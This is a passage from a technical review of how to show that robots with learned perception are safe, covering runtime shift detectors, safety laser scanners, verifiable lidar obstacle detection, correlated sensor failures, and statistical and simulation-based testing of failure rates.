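Farid and colleagues avoid the question of whether images look familiar by checking whether the robot performs worse than it should. They first train a policy with a PAC-Bayes bound, the kind of bound on performance in new environments that Majumdar, Farid and Sonar used for collision rates. Each completed run then receives a cost between 0 and 1. If C is the average cost over n new runs and B is the bound, the detector reports a harmful change when

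C > B + √(ln(1/δ′) / 2n).

The square root allows for bad luck when there are few runs. The probability of a false report is at most δ′ plus the probability that the bound is wrong. A similar test can show that the new environments are no harder than the old ones. If neither test succeeds, the detector reports that the result is inconclusive.

For example, suppose the corridor robot has a bound of 15% on its collision rate, and δ′ is 4%. After 10 runs, the detector reports a change only if at least 6 ended in a collision. After 100 runs, 28 collisions are enough. A detector that counts only collisions therefore can't report that the robot has left its operating domain until the robot has collided several times.

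Scoring near misses gives more information from each run. For the drone, Farid and colleagues used a penalty that rises as the drone passes closer to an obstacle. In the simulated test in which the standard detectors flagged almost everything, their method flagged only 0.1% of the test sets. On the real drone, after 10 flights in each condition, it detected the strongest wind but did not reach the required confidence for obstacle courses with narrower gaps. In a separate experiment, a robot arm trained to grasp mugs was given bowls instead, and the method detected the change from three attempts.

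This method suits decisions between runs, such as whether a company should keep using its robots in a new building. It can't replace an alarm that stops the robot in front of a chair, because the cost is known only after the run. Farid and colleagues suggest predicting the costs in advance, which could allow earlier warnings but would make the result depend on the prediction.

### Limits of detectability

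A monitor for unfamiliar inputs must recognise kinds of images that its developers never collected. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines when an algorithm can learn to do this from familiar data alone. It proves that no algorithm can succeed for all possible sources of unfamiliar data if these may overlap with the familiar data. Under some conditions, learning is impossible even without overlap.

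Fang and colleagues also identify cases where a detector can be learned, for instance when the unfamiliar images clearly differ from the familiar ones in both content and style. A robot trained in offices might therefore learn to detect that it is in a forest. A runway with yellow lines instead of white ones is a much harder case. They conclude that developers should not expect a universal detector and will need different algorithms for different settings.

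In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) find that several negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learning. The strict definition requires one sample size that is enough for every case, while the weaker one lets the required size vary between cases. But under the weaker definition, an engineer who doesn't know which case she faces may not know when she has enough data.

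Li and colleagues measured a practical limit on detection by training a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real monitor could not do. Even this classifier could not cleanly separate the two in the harder sets. Using only the most informative features improved a distance-based detector by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best features for one kind of unfamiliar image made detection worse for others, so the engineer would have to know in advance which kind to expect.

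A vision-language model, a large network trained on images and text, could draw on much broader training data. An engineer can ask it whether a scene contains anything that might confuse the robot, and it may recognise yellow runway lines that were missing from a small classifier's training data. However, a sensible description of a scene doesn't show that another network has measured the distance to a chair correctly. If the model takes one second to answer, the corridor robot travels 1.5 m in that time, which is more than its stopping distance. The engineer could turn the answers into a score and calibrate it on recorded faults, as Sinha and colleagues do with their autoencoder, but she would still need enough faults, and they would have to resemble those in the new building.

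A monitor, like a latent filter, can't recover information missing from its input. If a clean glass door produces the same image as an open corridor, the robot needs another measurement, such as an ultrasonic echo from the glass, to tell them apart.

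## Can a separate safety sensor carry the burden?

A separate safety sensor can prevent collisions with objects it can physically detect. A simple sensor wired to the brakes stops the robot whatever the learned perception network outputs, and engineers can analyse this braking channel separately from the network, which is used for steering. The arrangement suits wheeled robots because they are safe when they stand still. It does not protect against an object that both the sensor and the network miss.

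### A warehouse robot with a safety scanner

Suppose a wheeled robot carries goods through a warehouse at 1.5 m/s, steering by camera and neural network. It has a safety laser scanner at its front, about 20 cm above the floor. The scanner sweeps an infrared beam through a horizontal plane many times a second and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. Engineers program a protective field into the scanner, an area in front of the robot that must stay clear. If something inside the field reflects the beam, the scanner switches off two output lines. The motors run and the brakes stay released only while both lines carry current, so the robot stops. The navigation computer is not part of this circuit and can't override it. A cut cable or a dead scanner also interrupts the current and stops the robot.

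The field must be at least as long as the stopping distance, which is 1.2 m if this robot has the corridor robot's brakes and reaction time. Engineers add margins, for example 0.1 m for measurement error and 0.15 m because the beam hits a person's shin and the toes stick out further, which makes the field 1.45 m long. At half the speed, a 0.66 m field is enough, so many robots switch to a shorter field when they slow down. At a tight corner, the robot has to slow down and use the shorter field, because the longer one would reach into the racks and stop it.

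This channel needs no map and no estimate of the robot's position, so it avoids most of the assumptions behind a reachability proof. It still relies on the brakes, and the calculation assumes the obstacle stands still. If a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the two collide about half a second after the person enters the field, when the robot is still moving at about 1.2 m/s.

### What the rating measures

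Machine builders rate safety functions on a scale of performance levels from a to e. The international standard for driverless industrial trucks requires level d for detecting people. At this level, the chain from scanner to brakes has less than a one-in-a-million chance per hour of failing dangerously. A fleet of 1,000 robots that each run 5,000 hours a year could therefore have up to five such failures a year. Each could injure someone only if a person was in the robot's way before the fault was detected.

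The probability refers to random hardware faults, such as a burnt-out transistor or a relay contact that welds shut. The rating also requires a certain circuit structure, usually two paths that check each other, and a development process that keeps out design and software errors. The rating does not measure whether the sensor can detect a particular object. If the beam passes under a tabletop and the robot hits the table, the scanner has still worked as rated. Manufacturers test detection separately, with objects such as dark cylinders about as thick as a leg.

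The same limitation applies to computers that run neural networks. A network that misses one person in 1,000 still misses one in 1,000 on hardware with the highest rating.

### What a planar scanner misses

| Hazard | What happens to the beam | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Overhanging load, tabletop, raised fork | passes underneath | a second sensor that covers the robot's full height |
| Edge of a loading dock, stairs | continues over the edge, so the field appears clear | a downward-facing sensor, or a barrier at the edge |
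| Clean glass | mostly passes through or reflects away | opaque film at scanner height |
| Empty pallet, fork tip, a hand on the floor | passes above | a lower scanner, or a bumper that stops the robot on contact |

A camera network can detect many of these hazards, but the robot then relies on learned perception alone to avoid them. Sensors that cover a volume instead of a plane could close part of the gap. *Sonair Hits Robotics Milestone with First Certified 3D Ultrasonic Safety Sensor* (Begg, 2026) reports on one such device, an ultrasonic sensor. Sound reflects well from glass, but soft clothing returns a weaker echo than a hard surface.

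Some hazards are unrelated to obstacle detection. EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety*, a July 2026 opinion piece, describes a robot in a New Jersey warehouse that punctured a can of bear repellent in 2018. More than 50 workers needed treatment on site and 24 went to hospital. According to the piece, the robot did what its designers intended, but its safety system did not account for what the robot was carrying.

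### Robots that fall when they stop

Cutting the power makes a wheeled robot safe but makes a two-legged robot fall over. EHS Today gives weights of up to 150 pounds (68 kg) for humanoids and notes that one may fall next to a worker or across an exit. If a rigid pole 1.75 m tall tips over, its top hits the floor at about 7 m/s. A real robot would partly fold up, but its protective field still has to cover the area where it could fall in any direction, as well as its stopping distance.

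Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, therefore uses a category 1 stop. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* explains that the motors keep their power while the robot slows down and lose it only afterwards. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* adds that the power stays on until the robot can stop without falling.

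This weakens the separation between the channels. The warehouse robot stops even if its battery, motors and software all fail, but the humanoid needs all three for another second or so. The engineer therefore has to count the software that keeps it balanced as part of the safety function. Automation World reports that Digit's safety controller meets performance level d, but a rating for the controller that commands the stop doesn't show that the robot will stay upright while stopping.

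Walking also tilts the scanner. If the body leans forward 5°, a beam that starts 20 cm above the floor hits the floor after 2.3 m. If it leans back 5°, the beam is 37 cm above the floor at a distance of 2 m and misses anything lower.

For now, fences provide the protection that a safety sensor would. Agility Robotics writes in *Built for the Real World* that every humanoid it has deployed works behind physical barriers when its motion or stability poses a risk. According to Stacker, no safety standard existed for two-legged robots that must balance actively, and Agility is leading development of the first.

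### A lidar algorithm with provable limits

A car has to detect obstacles tens of metres ahead and distinguish them from the road surface, which may slope, so it can't stop for everything in a fixed plane. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) derives strict limits for a classical lidar algorithm that detects obstacles this way without any trained parts.

The algorithm, called Depth Clustering, uses a lidar with many lasers stacked at fixed angles. For each direction it receives a column of points, starting with the point on the ground nearest the car. It calculates the slope of the line from each point to the next. The slope is 0° between two points on a flat road and 90° between two on an upright wall. Where the slope changes by more than 10°, the algorithm marks the start of an obstacle.

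Suppose two neighbouring beams hit an upright obstacle. The line from the last ground point to the first obstacle point has some slope a, and the line between the two obstacle points has a slope of 90°. The slope therefore changes first by a and then by 90° − a. At least one of these changes is 45° or more, far above the threshold, so the algorithm always detects the obstacle. The argument holds for a pedestrian, a sofa or an overturned lorry, and no comparable argument exists for a neural network.

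The detection range then follows from geometry. If neighbouring beams are 0.2° apart, they hit an upright surface about 10 cm apart at a distance of 30 m. Any obstacle at least 21 cm high catches two of them. At 60 m, the obstacle has to be 42 cm high. The proof relies on several conditions:

- Every beam that hits a solid surface within range must produce a measurable reflection. Fog, dust, smoke and rain can violate this condition, as can extremely absorbent, reflective or transparent surfaces.
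- The obstacle must be wide enough to catch a beam. For the lidar in the team's data set, this means 17 cm at 75 m.
- At least one beam must hit the ground in front of the obstacle. On the same vehicle the first beam reaches the ground at 6.7 m, so closer obstacles need additional sensors.

Further versions of the theorem allow for leaning obstacles, a gap under the obstacle, sloping ground and measurement noise. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) applies the limits to air taxis. This requires that a missing reflection within the sensor's range always means no solid surface is present, but a glass skylight could violate that condition.

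### Guarding the network's missed obstacles

*Perception Simplex* (2022), by the same team, uses this algorithm to check a network's output. The name comes from the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, reliable controller takes over from a capable but unproven one when necessary. Ordinary self-driving software, here Baidu's Apollo, drives the car, while a safety layer runs Depth Clustering and compares its obstacles with the network's. If an obstacle is missing from the network's output and the car could hit it before stopping, the safety layer brakes. The safety layer needs the obstacle's distance and the line on the road that the car must not cross, but it doesn't need a label for the obstacle.

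The car also has to drive slowly enough to stop within the guaranteed detection range. The highest safe speed is

v = √((a·L)² + 2·a·D) − a·L,

where a is the braking deceleration, L the delay of the software, and D the detection range minus a safety margin. With 7.5 m/s² of braking, a delay of 0.01 s and an obstacle as tall as the back of a car (0.75 m), Bansal and colleagues obtain 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h. This implies a D of only about 21 m, although the lidar in their simulation has a range of 100 m.

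The delay looks too short, since in the paper's own measurements obstacle detection took up to 38 ms and the rest of the safety layer up to 10 ms. Using the 48 ms total lowers the safe speed only slightly, to 17.4 m/s. Weather has a larger effect. By the paper's rule of thumb, haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth, or 10 m, and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth, or 1 m. At those ranges, the formula gives safe speeds of about 12 m/s in haze and 3.6 m/s in dense fog.

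They tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, a collection of recorded drives. Of 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk, the automatic evaluation counted 7,402 as detected and 163 as missed. The team inspected the 163 by hand and concluded that none were real misses. In 153 cases they judged that the labelled box was too large or in the wrong place, and in the other ten the algorithm had split one vehicle into two boxes.

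This is a good result, but it supports a weaker claim than the number of obstacles suggests. Most of the 7,565 obstacles are the same vehicles and people in successive frames. If the 16 scenes are the independent units, finding no misses in any of them shows with 99% confidence only that fewer than a quarter of such scenes contain a miss. The annotators also worked with the lidar data, so they probably would not have labeled an object invisible to the lidar, and it could not count as missed.

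In simulation, the team removed a vehicle ahead from the network's output and tested 80 combinations of the car's speed and distance. Below 17.71 m/s, the guarded car had the same outcomes as a car that braked fully from the start. Some of these runs still ended in a crash, because even full braking cannot stop a car from 15 m/s within 10 m. Above 17.71 m/s, the guarded car crashed more often than the car that braked from the start. The test supports the mechanism but does not establish a failure rate on real roads, because it covers only one traffic situation with artificial faults.

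The proof also leaves out the algorithm's later steps, which filter out noise and group points into obstacles. A noise filter could in principle discard a real obstacle. The guarantee is also limited to obstacles that stand still or move away from the car.

The biggest difference from the warehouse scanner is that the safety layer does nothing if the network has detected the obstacle, even when the planner then drives into it. Bansal and colleagues defend this with the example of a deer on the road. Hitting the deer may be better than swerving or braking into other traffic, and the safety layer can't determine when that is the case. But they also list the Tempe accident among the four fatal crashes that motivate their design. Uber's software tracked the pedestrian, so a safety layer that brakes only for objects missing from the network's output might not have braked for her.

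### Shared misses

Two channels together miss an obstacle with probability

P(both miss) = P(network misses) × P(sensor misses, given that the network has missed).

Suppose the network and the sensor each miss one obstacle in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle one time in a million. But if the sensor misses 5% of the obstacles that the network misses, both miss one obstacle in 20,000, which is 50 times as often.

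The two channels are unlikely to fail independently because many causes affect both. A camera and a laser can both miss a clean glass door, dust weakens both signals, and a low sun can dazzle both receivers. Training can also link their failures. If annotators label camera images with the help of lidar data, glass and black surfaces may have no labels, and the network may learn to treat them as free space.

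Copies of the same system are the most likely to fail together. Bansal and colleagues note that replicating a computer doesn't protect against faults in the algorithm the copies share, and they recommend using a different sensor or method for the same function. Training another network is not different enough, because the five TaxiNet versions shared errors. A network and a laser scanner presumably share fewer failures, but Bansal and colleagues did not measure how many, because they produced the network's misses artificially.

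An engineer can measure how often the sensor misses obstacles that the network has also missed by collecting such obstacles and checking how many the sensor detects. If it detects all of 90, she can be 99% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of them. If it detects all of 459, she can claim fewer than 1% with the same confidence. For a network that misses one obstacle in 1,000, this puts the rate at which both miss below one in 100,000, but collecting the 459 misses requires the network to encounter about 459,000 obstacles. Demonstrating a joint miss rate of one in a million directly would take about 4.6 million obstacles with no joint misses.

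These figures depend on the operating domain. In a warehouse without glass, the shared fraction may be tiny, while in an office, glass doors alone may account for most joint misses.

### Should AI be part of the safety function?

EHS Today's piece argues that AI may guide a warehouse robot but must never decide whether the robot stops for a worker. Nobody can fully predict how a learned system behaves in rare situations, so the system has no true fail-safe. The piece therefore calls for an independent safety layer with defined, verifiable logic. Automation World's *Why Industrial Operators Need Open Platform Ecosystems For AI-Driven Robotics* describes a similar division of work, in which AI interprets the task, a controller moves the robot, and a safety system governs when and how the robot may move.

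Companies that build AI-based human detection reply that a simple sensor can't distinguish people from other objects. A humanoid that picks boxes from a shelf has to reach towards the shelf, so a protective field that stops it for every object would make it useless. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, a humanoid maker says that the robot must recognise an approaching person as a human, not a stone pillar, and then power down some of its parts. The maker claims to have solved this problem.

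On 22 June 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced Halos for Robotics, a package of computing hardware, safety software and inspection services for robots. Agility is building the hardware and base software into its own human detection system for Digit. OODA Loop's *Agility Robotics sharpens safety focus* reports that Agility has a prototype meant to work close to people and aims to sell it from early 2027.

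The clearest example in NVIDIA's technical post is an autonomous forklift that loads trailers. Inside a trailer, the forklift's safety sensors wrongly register the walls and cargo as obstacles, so it crawls or stops. NVIDIA's design adds cameras to the building and a network that detects people in the loading area. While the forklift is inside the trailer and the network detects nobody, the system mutes the forklift's onboard safety functions. The system turns these functions back on when a worker enters the area, or when a monitor detects that a camera is blocked or the images are unfamiliar.

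NVIDIA claims that this gives higher throughput and more reliable safety than onboard sensors alone. The throughput claim is plausible, but the safety claim needs evidence because muting removes the second channel when the network detects nobody. If the network misses one entry in 1,000 and workers enter 20 times per shift while the forklift is muted, the forklift will stay muted with an undetected worker in the area about once every 50 shifts. Without muting, a worker would go undetected only if the onboard sensors missed them too. The monitor would not help if the images looked ordinary.

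The logic that decides on muting runs on an isolated part of the chip, which protects it against faults in the main computer but not against an incorrect output from the network. NVIDIA also cites more than 18,000 engineering years of work on vehicle safety and over 22,000 safety mechanisms on the chip. These figures concern the development process and hardware faults, and neither the post nor the press release gives the rate at which the network misses people.

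The state of certification in June 2026, according to NVIDIA's two documents, was as follows.

| Item | Status | What the status covers |
|---|---|---|
| Thor chip and Halos Core, the base software | inspected by TÜV SÜD, a testing company | the functional safety standard for cars |
| IGX Thor computer, Halos OS and sensor link | inspection by TÜV Rheinland, another testing company, under way | readiness for functional safety certification |
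| Trailer-loading example | "safety concept" inspected by TÜV Rheinland | the concept, not an installed system |
| NVIDIA's inspection laboratory | accredited by a US accreditation board | the laboratory's competence and impartiality |
| Agility's human detection for Digit | not yet certified | final third-party certification still to come |

The two sides disagree mainly about whether a learned detector may cancel a stop. A detector that only adds stops to the scanner's can detect a tabletop or a pallet that the scanner misses, and on a wheeled robot its errors mostly cause delays, so critics have little reason to object to that use. But if a detector mutes the scanner or replaces a fence, missing one person can remove the protection altogether. EHS Today advises buyers to ask which performance level a safety system has reached and what happens when the AI is wrong. If the detector can mute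 the scanner, buyers should also ask how often it misses a person in a building like theirs.

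## How much testing shows that a robot is safe enough?

Testing alone can show that a robot fails in fewer than one run in a hundred, but hardly ever that it fails in fewer than one in a million. To claim fewer than one failure in N runs, an engineer who only counts outcomes needs about 3N runs without a failure. She treats the robot as a black box, without needing to know how the network, the planner and the safety sensor work together or to have a bound on the perception error.

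### The rule of three

Suppose the corridor robot collides with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. The probability of n runs without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. The engineer looks for the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives the rule of three:

p ≈ 3/n.

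After 300 runs without a collision, we can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of runs end in one. This limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of runs. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, as it does when calculating how many rooms a calibrated margin needs, so the same claim requires about 460 runs without a collision.

The 95% means that a robot with a collision rate of 1% or more would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the robot's collision rate is below 1%. Many robots with rates below 1% would also fail. A robot that collides in 0.5% of runs, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without a collision. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%.

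Collisions during the test make the claim weaker or the test longer.

| Collisions in the test | Bound after 300 runs | Runs needed to claim "below 1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 299 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 473 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 628 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 773 |

The engineer has to choose the number of runs beforehand. If she adds runs after each collision until the bound looks good enough, the true confidence is below 95%.

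### Miles without a death

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars. In 2013, US traffic caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that it is at least as safe, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years.

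That is the best case. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone can't demonstrate safety against fatal accidents before a car goes on sale. Testing is feasible for more common outcomes, such as injuries. People reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough.

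### What a driverless fleet has shown

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. This is almost the 275 million miles needed, but those miles must be driven without a death. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, and says its mileage is still too low for a statistically significant comparison of them with human drivers' fatal crashes. It does compare more common outcomes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

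| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The first row corresponds to about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Three is a small number, but even the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the crash rate is about 0.03 per million miles, far below the human rate. This is strong evidence that these cars have had fewer serious crashes than human drivers in the same places.

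The comparison depends on whether analysts count crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo counts its own crashed vehicles, so its rate should be compared with the vehicle figure. Using the crash figure would make its cars look worse than they are. Waymo also corrects for injury crashes that people never report to the police.

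The results apply to surface streets in cities with little snow, and analysts have noted that the cars are restricted to urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The results also include every crash, whatever its cause, so they measure the whole service, including remote assistance, rather than the perception network alone. Waymo uses these data as a check after release and decides by other means whether a new version is ready.

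Robots in other settings need their own records, because their speeds, surroundings and possible injuries differ. For example, a maker of warehouse robots would need 3 million operating hours without an injury to show a rate below one injury per million hours. A fleet of 1,000 robots that each run 5,000 hours a year could log those hours in about seven months, but ten prototypes would need 60 years. The maker could therefore confirm the claim only after selling the robots.

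### Runs that count for less

The reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, in a post quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that the mileage argument assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. The argument also assumes that the runs are independent, and both assumptions often fail.

Suppose the engineer did 30 of her 300 runs in each of ten buildings. If the robot's failures depend mainly on the building, for instance on whether it has glass doors, 30 runs in one building provide little more evidence than one run. In the extreme case, she has only ten independent trials, and her 95% bound on the failure rate rises from 1% of runs to 26% of buildings. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, concede that independence is "only approximate, at best" for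 the successive decisions of a car's safety monitor.

Test sites can also differ from the places where customers use the robot. Suppose the robot hits 5% of the glass doors it encounters and nothing else. If only one test run in 100 passes a glass door, the collision rate in the test is 0.05%, and the robot has an 86% chance of completing 300 runs without a collision. In a building where half the runs pass a glass door, the collision rate is 2.5%. Crash rates on real roads also vary by place. In Waymo's benchmarks, human drivers have 0.39 serious crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix.

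Software updates are a third problem. A retrained network may miss chairs that the old one detected, so strictly speaking the count starts again at zero with every new version. Waymo pools miles from different releases to get enough of them. The pooled figures describe the service's past record well, but they include almost no miles from an update released last week.

The records may also lack the detail needed to estimate how often a system fails dangerously. In Salako and Muhammad's example, a safety monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two false alarms and two missed dangers. If the log records four errors but not their types, the number of missed dangers could be anything from zero to four, and the 95% upper bound on their rate anything from 0.006% to 0.018%. Salako and Muhammad show that reliability claims based on such logs can be dangerously optimistic even when an assessor tries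 to use the logs cautiously.

Interventions are harder still to count. If a monitor or a human operator stops the robot, nobody sees whether it would have hit the chair, so someone has to reconstruct the rest of the run from the recordings. The reconstruction depends on a model and may be wrong. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) also argues against basing safety claims on a falling rate of operator takeovers. The trend can help a company plan development, but it doesn't measure accidents.

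### Crediting earlier evidence

The rule of three leaves out what the engineer knew before the first run. She may already have a verified braking channel, simulation results and the records of similar robots. Bayesian inference can include this evidence through a prior, a probability distribution over the failure rate that she states before the test. But if the test produces few failures or none, the result depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior, which she usually can't justify.

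Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. In the version of Zhao and colleagues, the engineer states only her confidence θ that the robot's failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal g. Many priors agree with this statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the lowest confidence after the test. For a test without failures, this prior puts the whole of θ exactly at the goal and all the remaining doubt just above p, the failure rate she wants to rule out. A robot much worse than p would probably have failed during the test, so a robot barely worse than p is the hardest to exclude. After n clean runs, her confidence that the failure rate is at most p is at least

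θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Suppose the goal for the corridor robot is one collision in 10,000 runs, and the engineer wants 95% confidence that it collides in no more than 1% of runs. If she is 90% confident before testing that the robot meets the goal, her odds start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1, which is 95% confidence. Each clean run multiplies the odds by 0.9999/0.99, or about 1.01, so 76 clean runs are enough. If she is only 10% confident, her odds start at 1 to 9 and she needs 517 clean runs. The rule of three requires about 300 in either case.

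The same calculation for fatal accidents, with a goal 100 times better than human drivers, gives 69 million miles for a prior confidence of 90% and 476 million for 10%. Zhao and colleagues point out that much weaker claims may be enough for robots in restricted industrial or agricultural areas. Showing that a robot fails less than once per 1,000 miles, with a goal of one failure in 10,000 and 90% prior confidence, takes fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles, compared with about 3,000 by the rule of three.

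Failures greatly increase the testing a robot needs. In an example with 43 deaths, showing that the death rate is 20% below that of human drivers takes 79 billion miles under the conservative method and 5 billion under the classical calculation.

The method can also count an earlier software version's record as partial evidence for a new version. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles without a death. If the engineer is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If she is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million, and if she is 80% confident, about 170 million. Beyond some point, more death-free miles with the old version increase the number the new version needs. A very long clean record suggests that the old version was very safe, so the new one could more easily be worse.

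The method depends on the engineer being able to defend her prior confidence. For a simple braking channel, she can cite its verification and the history of similar devices. It is much harder to justify 90% confidence in a new perception network, and with 10% confidence the method requires more testing than the rule of three. No amount of testing can support a claim stricter than the goal either, because her prior doesn't specify how far below the goal the rate is likely to be.

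### Looking for failures in simulation

A simulator can run thousands of trials overnight, but in most random trials a good robot drives safely past the chair. A failure search deliberately looks for collisions. The software varies the lighting, the robot's speed and the chair's position, keeps the variations that come closest to a collision, and varies those further. Simulated failures of the taxiing aircraft similarly led Chakraborty and colleagues to the misleading runway marking.

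A failure search shows how a robot fails, but it doesn't measure how often the robot would fail in normal use. If 50 of the 1,000 runs in a search end in collisions, that doesn't mean the robot would collide in 5% of normal runs, because the runs in the search were selected to be dangerous.

Importance sampling also concentrates on dangerous runs but corrects for having done so. The engineer draws situations x from a distribution q that contains more danger than the real distribution r, and gives each failure the weight r(x)/q(x):

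failure rate ≈ (1/N) × the sum of r(x)/q(x) over all runs that fail.

Suppose a low sun shines straight into the camera in one run out of 10,000, and the robot collides in half of these runs and in no others. The collision rate is 0.005%, so an engineer would need about 2 million ordinary runs to see 100 collisions. If she makes the sun shine into the camera in half of her simulated runs, she needs only about 400. She then weights each collision by 1/5,000, because the glare is 5,000 times as common in her simulation as in ordinary runs. Her estimate is (100 × 1/5,000) / 400, or 0.005%, and it is about as precise as the one from 2 million runs.

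This works only for dangers that the engineer or her software has identified. Suppose the robot also collides in one in 10,000 ordinary runs for an unrelated reason. The 200 simulated runs without the low sun would probably not include such a collision, so the estimate would stay at 0.005%, a third of the true rate.

### Perception-error models

Rendering a realistic image for every step of a simulated run and processing it with a large network takes a lot of computation. A perception-error model replaces both the renderer and the network. It takes the true positions of the obstacles from the simulator and returns a list of obstacles with random errors like those of the real perception system. It resembles the surrogates used for proofs, but it is meant to generate typical errors for many trials. *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (2022) notes that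 these models allow large-scale testing even in low-fidelity simulators.

Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, built such models from nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 recorded driving scenes of 20 s each. They replayed the sensor data through the perception software of Baidu's Apollo and compared its output with the human annotations. They divided the car's surroundings into zones 10 m deep and 30° wide, with four levels of visibility for each. For each combination of zone and visibility level, the model contains the probability that a detected object stays detected, the probability that a missed one reappears, and the spread of the errors in distance and direction. Because each detection depends on the previous one, the model reproduces some of the clustering of misses that average accuracy hides.

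They made three models, one for a front camera, one for lidar, and one for camera, lidar and radar together, and connected each to Apollo's driving software in a simulator. The car drove 500 times through each of three scenarios. The table gives the share of runs in which the car came within 1 m of the pedestrian or vehicle, which they consider as serious as a collision.

| Scenario | Camera | Lidar | All sensors |
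|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses in front of the car | 99.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Slow vehicle ahead | 61.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Both together | 59.0% | 0% | 0% |

In the first scenario, the camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the lidar model did. The camera car failed because the model's position errors were so large that the planner didn't foresee a collision. Comparing detection rates would not have revealed this. The camera car was safer in the combined scenario than in the one with only the pedestrian, because two potential obstacles made it drive more slowly.

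If there are no close approaches in 500 runs, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.6% on their rate. This bound applies only to the modelled errors in that scenario. The error model can only drop or displace objects that are present, so it leaves out false obstacles.

*Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) combines a perception-error model with importance sampling to test an automatic braking system that uses a camera-based obstacle detector. During the simulations, the software learns which perception errors lead to failures in each state and samples those errors more often. The paper reports accurate estimates of rare failure probabilities from a practical number of simulations, and finds that the choice of safety measure affects how well the software learns to sample likely failures.

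### The gap between simulated and real images

The main objection to testing in simulation is that it measures the failure rate of a simulated robot. A perception network reacts to textures, reflections and sensor noise that a renderer reproduces only roughly, so it may do better or worse on rendered images than on real ones. Piazzoni and colleagues cite experiments in which networks trained on synthetic driving images transferred poorly to real ones, and vice versa. More runs do not reduce this error. For example, if the simulator draws every glass door with a visible frame, a million runs without a failure provide no evidence about how the robot handles frameless doors.

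Supporters of perception-error models reply, correctly, that a simulator doesn't need realistic images if the planner receives errors with the right distribution. But testers must still show that the distribution is right. The nuScenes recordings come from Boston and Singapore, so a model built from them contains the errors that Apollo makes in those two cities. Piazzoni and colleagues say that properly validating a model based on real data would require physical tests. They consider it easier but less effective to check that the modelled errors match the recorded ones in size and distribution.

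### Correcting the simulator with real trials

Engineers can measure the gap by running some trials twice, once in reality and once in a simulated copy. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use such pairs to correct the result of many further simulations:

estimate = average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the pairs.

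Suppose the corridor robot reaches its goal in 90% of 1,000 simulated rooms. In 60 rooms that the engineer has also physically built, it succeeds in 88% of the simulated runs and 80% of the real ones. The simulator overestimates the success rate by 8 percentage points, and subtracting this from 90% gives a corrected estimate of 82%. Badithela and colleagues put a confidence interval around this estimate. The simulator's quality affects the interval's width but not its validity.

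The tests used a robot arm that picks up objects, not a navigating robot. Each attempt was scored between 0 and 1, with partial credit for a successful grasp, and real trials on about 120 objects were paired with simulated trials. For a controller trained to pick up a tomato, the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. With 60 pairs and 700 extra simulations, the 90% confidence interval shrank from 0.187 to 0.16. The method needed over 25% fewer real trials than it would take to get an equally narrow interval from real trials alone. For a general-purpose robot model with a correlation of 0.59, it needed over 20% fewer.

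In another test with the same model, the correlation was about −0.05, and the simulations gave no benefit. The correction helps only if the differences between paired scores vary less than the real scores. If real and simulated scores vary equally, this requires a correlation above 0.5. To raise the correlation, the team used the same random seed in both trials of a pair and, for each real run, averaged 20 simulated runs with slightly shifted starting positions.

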